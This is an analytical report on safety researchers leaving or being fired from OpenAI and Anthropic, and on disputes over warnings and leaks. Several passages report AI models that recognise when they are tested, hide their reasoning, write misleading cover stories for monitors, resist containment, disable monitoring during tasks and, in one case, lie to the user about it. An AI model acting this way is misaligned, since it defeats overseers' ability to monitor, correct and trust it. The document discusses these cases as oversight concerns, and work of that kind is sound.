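| Who | Employer and role | Left | Stated reason | Company's reply |
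|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI; he was vice-president of research | 2020–21 | Wanted a company that put safety first from the start | Altman supported the move |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google; senior researcher | May 2023 | To speak freely about AI's dangers | Google restated its commitment to a responsible approach |
| William Saunders | OpenAI; Superalignment researcher | February 2024 | Lost faith in how OpenAI would make decisions about AGI | OpenAI was "proud" of its safety record |
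| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI; governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI | As for Saunders |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI; chief scientist | May 2024 | A new project; he expressed confidence in OpenAI | Altman praised him |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI; co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do |
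| Miles Brundage | OpenAI; head of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | OpenAI supported his decision |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI; AGI Readiness | November 2024 | A change in culture; more use outside | – |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI; safety researcher | November 2024 (announced January 2025) | The race to AGI is a risky gamble | – |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic; head of safeguards research | February 2026 | Wanted to live by his values in a world "in peril" | Anthropic was grateful, but noted that he hadn't run its broader safeguards |
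| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI; research scientist | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI says ads will carry labels and won't influence answers |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI; head of robotics | March 2026 | The Pentagon deal lacked defined limits | OpenAI says it set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI; pretraining researcher | September 2026 | Both companies are racing to self-improving AI | No immediate reply from either |
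| David Robinson | OpenAI; oversaw safety reports for launches | Essay in October 2026 | The company's culture is too careless | OpenAI says it holds models back when it needs to |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic; head of research infrastructure | About September 2026 (letter of 1 December) | Anthropic's wish to lead speeds up the race | Declined to comment |

### Anthropic's founders and Hinton

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that they say they left to start a company that would put safety first. OpenAI declined to comment to Vox. Altman wrote in December 2020 that the group would probably focus less on products and more on research, but Anthropic did not develop that way.

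The group may also have had a more specific quarrel with Altman. *OpenAI #16*, by Mowshowitz (blogging as thezvi), reproduces a journalistic account in which Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft in 2019. The top demand concerned OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that got close to AGI first. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. In 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left over the Microsoft deal, and that it's unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. The deal could still have damaged his trust in Altman. By 2024 Anthropic was OpenAI's main rival, so its founders also had a commercial interest in how people remembered the split.

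Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, left Google at 75. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. He was warning about where the technology was heading, which required no inside information.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

Leike made the bluntest complaint that year, saying that safety culture had lost out to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*. He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and Kahn's sources later confirmed the shortage.

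Sutskever, who left the same week, wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. Nothing in the message suggests he left over the dangers, but it may have been incomplete, since he had voted to remove Altman six months earlier and soon co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

*OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing that he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Saunders reached a similar conclusion. In September 2024, he also told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's access controls would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Reuters' 2026 story about security lapses describes similarly loose access to OpenAI's code, but OpenAI says the code store holds no model weights. The story therefore makes Saunders's account more plausible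 but doesn't confirm that engineers could have taken a model.

Brundage was milder. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think the company's leaders would find this controversial. He left mainly because he wanted more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish. Campbell, who had worked with him, left about a month later. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she cited a change in the company's culture after important colleagues left. Adler also left that November. When he announced his departure two months later, he called the race to AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025).

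Campbell's case shows how one resignation can lead to another, so several departures in a row are weaker evidence of a problem than if each person had decided alone. But some people did decide alone. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she gave notice in May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and that she shared their concerns.

The number of safety staff who left may also overstate how many left over the dangers. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained. He thought people were individually giving up. Fortune names eight of those who had gone, including Schulman, but some of them may have found a job they liked better.

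### Advertising, weapons and ordinary career moves

The people who left AI companies around early 2026 had quite different reasons, though Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the exits as a wave of staff sounding alarms.

Hitzig objected to advertising. Tech Brew (2026) reports that in her *New York Times* essay she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and called users' conversations with ChatGPT an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She thought OpenAI's promises about ads would weaken once the company depended on the revenue. Her argument about incentives is reasonable, but it concerns privacy and manipulation and doesn't depend on what happens with superintelligence.

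Kalinowski left over the Pentagon contract. She complained that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails, according to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch article. Her statement expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team", and Gizmodo notes that Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Her complaint about haste is therefore not much in dispute, though OpenAI disputes that the deal lacks adequate limits.

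Others wanted more freedom in their research, or just a new job. Landymore, of the website Futurism, mentions Tom Cunningham, an economist who reportedly left OpenAI because it had become reluctant to publish unflattering findings about AI's effect on the economy. VKTR lists two researchers who left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma to "start something new". At least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in the summer of 2025, by digidai's count. Meta is also trying to build superintelligence, so they are unlikely to have left in protest against building it.

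Sharma is the hardest to classify. He writes in his letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, that the world is in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. He says he repeatedly saw how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society at large. He also praises his colleagues' integrity and says he hopes to study poetry. Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

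A footnote partly explains why the letter is so vague. Sharma had written about these pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one on planning for high-risk situations and one on transparency and accountability within Anthropic. He says he would like to share them but confidentiality agreements prevent it, so the letter's vagueness is poor evidence that he had nothing specific to say. Outsiders know that a senior safety researcher had thought carefully about how Anthropic could hold itself to account, but not what had worried him or how the company responded.

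### Coxon's charge against both companies

Coxon is a 27-year-old Briton who had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, from earlier in 2026, at Anthropic, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. (Fortune's headline on an Associated Press story, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), wrongly puts him at Anthropic for three years.) On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly.

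Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces Coxon's argument. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed what is at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they must get there first. Coxon called this a gamble that shouldn't be launched "from a private company’s Slack". He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment at top speed should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way. He was optimistic about coordination because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible. But he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

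This is consistent with what he told Axios, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He accused the companies of running an unacceptable risk, which a company can do while following all its own rules. He finally quit because of the pressure to win and the growing difficulty of monitoring the models. He told Axios that it was "just a daily fact" of working with them that they know when they're being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

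*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

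Their posts are good evidence for Coxon's claims about what his colleagues believe and why they carry on, but not for the charge of irresponsibility. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" and that the risk from present models was low. He worries instead about a future system that emerges from AI improving itself. His 10% was a personal estimate, though some news stories later attributed it to Anthropic.

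The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that neither company immediately replied to Coxon. But OpenAI's chief scientist had warned the day before that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

Coxon's job let him see how quickly models were improving and how his colleagues talked about it. He was less likely to know what the safety teams had found or what executives were discussing, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He also couldn't learn from the job how likely extinction is. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, who doubts that self-improving AI will bring an "intelligence explosion" because he expects bottlenecks that take years to clear.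 Masad's company builds on Anthropic's models, so he also has direct experience of them. He and Coxon disagree about what will happen next, and an employee's access to today's models does little to resolve that disagreement.

Sceptics also suspect that warnings like these are meant to make the products seem powerful. Coxon had no Anthropic shares, and his OpenAI shares gave him a reason not to attack OpenAI, so that is an unlikely motive for him. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion column, alleges that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Even if that is true, having help with publicity wouldn't show that he didn't believe his warning.

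### Robinson and the nuclear plant

Robinson spent more than three years at OpenAI. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He presumably saw what staff knew about each model shortly before its release and how much time they had to investigate it.

His essay in *The Atlantic* was called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Financial Express, he agreed with other recent leavers that companies aren't nearly careful enough, but thought people should look deeper than specific rules or new laws. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear.

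There is a decent case for iterative deployment, since real users find problems that no tester thought of and most of a chatbot's mistakes can be corrected. Robinson objects that it stops working once a single failure could be a disaster. He imagines rogue agents that work like teams of hackers, never sleep, and hold hospital computers for ransom. Another weakness is that some failures happen before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Robinson regards such incidents as typical of an industry where people work so quickly and flexibly.

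Robinson wants developers to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with careful planning and several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to catastrophe. How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a company relies on a pre-launch test, a monitor and a sandbox, and each fails 1% of the time (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a model can recognise when people are watching it, and so get past all three, the chance could be close to 1%. Nuclear engineers have a fairly good idea of what might cause several safeguards to fail at once, but AI developers often don't, which is probably why Robinson also calls for "new science" to bring autonomous systems under control.

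The comparison has other limits. Airlines became safe partly by investigating crashes, a form of the trial and error that Robinson says AI can no longer rely on. Airlines and nuclear plants also answer to regulators who can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. A careful culture might not have lasted in either industry without those regulators, so Robinson may be too quick to put culture ahead of law.

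OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It did slow work on GPT-6 Astra in August. But Robinson was complaining about everyday care, and a company that pauses occasionally can still rush the rest of the time.

French-Owen, who liked the company, supports Robinson's account of how fast OpenAI works. He wrote that his team built Codex in seven weeks, working most nights until 11 or midnight and coming in at weekends, as Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI* recounts. Unlike Robinson, French-Owen admired that pace. He was building a coding tool, while Robinson was writing about catastrophic risks.

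On the day Robinson's essay appeared, Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Time* that there was about a 50% chance "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He had already left OpenAI and DeepMind for other jobs, so he was giving an expert's forecast, not reporting what either company was doing in 2026.

### Zarkesh and the wish to stay ahead

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led its internal research infrastructure team. On 1 December 2026, about three months after leaving, he published a 4,000-word letter to his former colleagues. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) sets out the argument.

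Anthropic believes that only it will take the right precautions with the most powerful models. If that is true, keeping Anthropic ahead is altruistic, which makes it easier to justify compromises to that end. The reasoning also depends on a rival being reckless, since each advance at Anthropic looks like self-defence as long as staff see OpenAI as dangerous. Zarkesh wrote that the more charitably Anthropic viewed its competitors, the harder it would be to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. Staff therefore have a motive to think badly of OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI deserves it.

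He thinks the company's standards have slipped as a result. Anthropic first questioned whether to do capabilities research at all, then settled for staying near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally became comfortable pursuing models that help build their successors.

In the two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.2, an increase in enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts safety from 0.4 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 75%. If the leader also doubled its lead to 0.4, safety would rise to 0.5, higher than before enmity increased. In this model, Anthropic's strategy makes sense if pushing ahead widens its lead over less careful companies. Zarkesh's argument is stronger if rivals speed up in response, so that the lead stays much the same and everyone trusts each other less.

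Some of what Zarkesh describes is on the public record. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, and removed commitments to pause development under certain conditions. Murgia reports in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that Anthropic cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in promises made by only one company. Coxon and Marks describe the same belief about irresponsible rivals. So there is good evidence that this belief exists and that competition has changed Anthropic's commitments.

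It's much harder to show that Anthropic has sped up the race overall, because nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without it. Zarkesh led an infrastructure team, which doesn't give him special insight into that question. He came to his warmer view of OpenAI after leaving Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that conversations then persuaded him that he had been "far too cynical" about Altman. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI, came away with a lower opinion of it.

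Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, but Amodei has answered similar criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying Mythos, supporting California's SB 53, filtering dangerous biology very strictly and refusing the Pentagon's terms. Mowshowitz accepts that they did, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic no choice in several cases. These decisions are decent evidence against the idea that Anthropic always puts its lead first. Zarkesh doesn't claim that it does, and he credits the company with bringing in outside evaluators and delaying its next pretraining runs.

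He wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly, and thinks Anthropic can't lead by example among people it has alienated. He called OpenAI's publication of its pretraining scores "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same. Direct talks are a far smaller request than Coxon's temporary ban, and would be easy to try. But even if the two chief executives trusted each other, they could still face pressure from investors and from companies that weren't part of the conversation.

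### People who leave quietly, and people who stay

People who resign and speak out can usually afford to leave and are willing to be in the news, so they aren't a random sample of staff. People who leave happy rarely write about it, which makes French-Owen's essay unusual. Others leave unhappy but say nothing because they fear breaching a contract or hurting their friends. Journalists are also more likely to cover a letter about the end of the world than one about publication rules.

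The number of public resignations is a poor guide to how many people share the concern. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 researchers resign publicly because they think the work is too dangerous. If one in 20 of the researchers who think so would resign publicly, then 100 researchers, a tenth of the total, hold that view. If only one in 100 would, then 500 do, which is half the total.

The people who stay are also a selected group, because those who couldn't accept the work have left or never applied, and those who remain have reasons to think well of their employer. That makes it striking that Hubinger and Marks agree with Coxon about the danger. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which, if true, means the worry isn't confined to junior staff who don't know the full picture. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers also signed a letter in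 July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Resignations probably understate how many insiders take the danger seriously. They are a worse guide to how many think their own employer is behaving irresponsibly, which is where Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree.

Selection matters less for factual claims. Whether OpenAI's access controls were as weak as Saunders said doesn't depend on how unusual he was in saying so. Most of the public statements contain few such claims, partly because the details needed to check them are often confidential.

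Surveys can avoid some of these problems, but the best-known ones don't target staff at frontier developers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. These numbers are close to Hubinger's, but only about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and they answered before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic has also surveyed its own staff, but the results Landymore mentions are about how AI might affect their jobs.

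## What happens to staff who object without leaving?

Some staff at frontier developers have kept their jobs after saying alarming things in public, but other outspoken staff have been dismissed. Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, and Mills still called him Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other outspoken colleagues on 1 October.

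OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In the best-known cases it has cited leaks or other misconduct, and the employees have disputed its account. Very little of the evidence on either side is public.

### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on Superalignment, after an internal investigation into leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it wasn't clear what OpenAI thought they had leaked.

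*OpenAI #8*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (thezvi), summarises a podcast interview in which Aschenbrenner later gave his side. After a major security incident, he had sent the board his memo about Chinese espionage. He says the human resources department told him this worry was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo. Before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

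He says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says OpenAI told him that it dismissed him, rather than just warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised, including with the board, hadn't led to his dismissal.

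Aschenbrenner admits sharing a document. The dispute is over whether it was confidential, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same thing. By mid-January 2024, OpenAI was already worried enough about leaks to advertise for an "insider risk investigator", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. But it may have had other reasons to distrust him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he appears not to have signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, which 95% of staff signed.

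In February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, the month before. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, warning colleagues that it could harm users and that the company couldn't reliably keep teenagers away from the content. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". She had objected to the risks of a particular product, not to the development of powerful AI in general.

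### What the three researchers were working on

The dismissals of October 2026 are much better documented, and they grew out of an argument about how to monitor AI. A reasoning model such as o1 writes down its steps, called its chain of thought, and staff can read them for signs that it is cheating or planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Jasmine Wang, who later became the third person OpenAI dismissed.

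In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. Balesni and others then wrote a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

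Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he dealt with Greenblatt because METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs. They communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access.

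On 1 September, the tech news site The Information claimed that a new technique made GPT-6 Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but said he was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

### Phones, Signal chats and three meetings at 2 pm

OpenAI's security staff called in a group that included Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and fired them.

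| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | Using Signal wasn't approved, but it wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | As for Korbak |
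| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she reported one accidental click within minutes | The access itself wasn't the problem |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they deny giving The Information its story and say they don't know who did. They add that the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information.

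OpenAI responded the next day in a statement, printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). The company said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It also said it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company cited a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but didn't say what they were.

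### What remains unproven

OpenAI hasn't publicly accused any of the three of giving The Information its story. It hasn't said what the further breach of trust was, or whether all three took part in it. The researchers haven't produced evidence that their safety work was the real reason they were dismissed. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that Balesni told followers on X he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He doesn't seem certain, though. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that after the *Journal*'s investigation came out, he wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

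The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks the explanations look like a pretext. He points out in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour, yet the reasons they say they were given were weak and different for each person. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but one investigation could also have found different violations by different people, and a company might hold three dismissal meetings at once so that nobody could delete evidence.

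The timing also does little to show which of the two accounts is right, because OpenAI dismissed the three after months of advocacy and a month after a damaging leak.

OpenAI could also have acted in good faith and suspected the wrong people. An investigator looking for a leaker will naturally start with staff who talk to outsiders, and safety researchers do this more than most. As an invented example, suppose 200 people know a secret, exactly one of them leaked it, and 20 of them regularly talk to outside researchers. If each of those 20 is five times as likely to be the leaker as each of the other 180, there is about a 36% chance that the leaker is among the 20, so it makes sense to look at them first. But the chance that any particular three of them include the leaker is only about 5%.

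A search like this may also find violations that have nothing to do with the original leak. If other employees also use Signal but nobody checks their phones, the company can enforce a real rule and still punish mainly the people who work with outsiders. Much depends on how clear the rule was. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along.

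The company may have decent reasons for not publishing its evidence. Describing a leaked secret could confirm it to rivals, and employers usually keep personnel matters private. These reasons don't explain why OpenAI couldn't give the researchers a written explanation in confidence. An outside reviewer could also compare the messages with the policies in force at the time without making either public. (Whether the dismissals would count as retaliation under the law is a separate question.)

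### Reactions inside and outside OpenAI

Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI stayed silent. He argues that the company's record had earned it this scepticism, but accepts that it might have had no choice. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, complained that the company gives vague explanations and expects people to forget the story. Pamela Mishkin, also a former employee, called the dismissals a clear effort to undermine the companies' safety commitments. Neither seems to have had inside knowledge of this investigation.

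Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he has an obvious interest in the matter, but current staff would be taking a risk if they confirmed it publicly. Not knowing which conversations with outsiders might get them dismissed is enough to make them more careful, even if they don't think OpenAI acted in bad faith.

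The sharpest criticism came from Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by people who have worked inside a frontier developer or help whistleblowers. They noted that OpenAI had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two days before the dismissals, and said it had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. This criticism is a little unfair, because a company can agree to give evaluators certain information without letting each employee decide what to share. When OpenAI spoke to Forlini, it also didn't link the dismissals to communication with METR, although Korbak says that was the reason he heard.

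The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end or narrow its work with METR. In November OpenAI signed METR up again, on narrow terms. Mowshowitz quotes all three objecting to that month's agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access that Altman had already promised, and says nobody had a good answer.

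### A Right to Warn

Staff can make themselves harder to punish by objecting together. In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* counts eleven current or former OpenAI staff, plus one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

They asked frontier developers to commit to four principles:

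- A company won't make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
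- It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding, because it would let an employee break confidentiality in some circumstances. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. But an employee and a company could easily disagree about whether a process was adequate or had failed. For example, a company that studied a warning carefully and dismissed it would say the process had worked, but the employee who raised it might not agree.

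OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Platformer criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The lack of detail made their warning hard to assess, but many of them were still bound by the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about.

### Pacing the Frontier

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had far more signatories. Wang put the total at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, so the number of current OpenAI employees willing to sign such a letter had risen almost a hundredfold in two years, though the company had also grown a lot.

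Wang described the petition as asking the US government to pace AI development. Her co-signatories on the October letter credit her with coining the term "pacing". The *Journal* describes the petition as a call for an international effort to slow down so that safety research can keep up. By either description, signatories didn't have to reveal a secret or accuse an employer of anything, which probably made it easier to sign than "A Right to Warn". Hundreds of Wang's colleagues had also signed the petition, so it is unlikely that the petition alone explains her dismissal.

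Companies may also find this request easier to accept, because a slowdown that governments impose on everyone would set a developer back less against its rivals than stopping alone. Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing in September, after Coxon's resignation, though that doesn't commit their companies to any particular limit. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and wanted to keep moving at full speed.

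### What anonymous insiders told Axios

Other staff have talked to reporters anonymously. On 24 November 2026, Mills published an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

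Their main worry was much the same as that of the three dismissed researchers. Sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In some internal tests, models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Several employees also thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits first.

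OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model for more security work. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report contains no response from executives to the charge that they would choose profits over safety.

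Mills had two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story like this, and some of their claims fit the public record. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. But some of Mills's sources were outside the companies, and she doesn't say how many were current employees or how many had seen the tests themselves. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen or several thousand. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether a model that was "impossible to contain" had broken out of a strong sandbox or a weak one.

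Keeping models internal, as some staff want, would stop the public from misusing them, but a model that deceives its monitors may be most dangerous inside the company, where it has access to code and computing power. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers also see risks in internal use. If the models can't be controlled, the people who want to stop training have the more consistent position, but also the one a company would find hardest to accept.

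### When is a warning a leak?

Companies would like staff to report dangers without revealing secrets, but sometimes the dangerous thing is itself a secret. If a new architecture makes a model cheaper or smarter but also hides its reasoning, an employee can't fully explain the risk without describing the architecture, and that description would be valuable to rivals. Anthropic's ban on showing METR its model architectures is clear, but it would stop an employee from telling METR about the sort of change that worried Balesni.

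A warning can reveal confidential work even when it leaves out the details. If a researcher at OpenAI suddenly starts urging everyone to avoid a certain type of design, a well-informed outsider might guess that OpenAI is working on it, though the researcher has shared no documents.

Whether a warning counts as a leak also depends on who hears it. Aschenbrenner sent his memo to OpenAI's own board, which can't sensibly be called a leak, but he sent his brainstorming document to outsiders. A conversation with an approved evaluator falls between the two. The channel can be just as ambiguous, since disappearing messages protect secrets if a phone is stolen but also destroy the record an investigator would need to establish what someone said.

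The case for enforcing confidentiality is strong. Rivals and foreign governments want these secrets, and OpenAI had good reason to fear spies when it was investigating. If each employee could decide which secrets were important enough to share, the company couldn't promise anyone, including outside evaluators, that it would keep them. A company is also less likely to let evaluators in if it can't trust its own staff to respect the terms.

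Leaks can also make AI less safe. If one company has found a way to make models more capable but harder to monitor, every competitor can learn from a news story that the method works, and some may copy it. This is roughly why Korbak and colleagues say the article about Astra hurt their cause. Someone who wanted to warn the public about the technique might have helped spread it.

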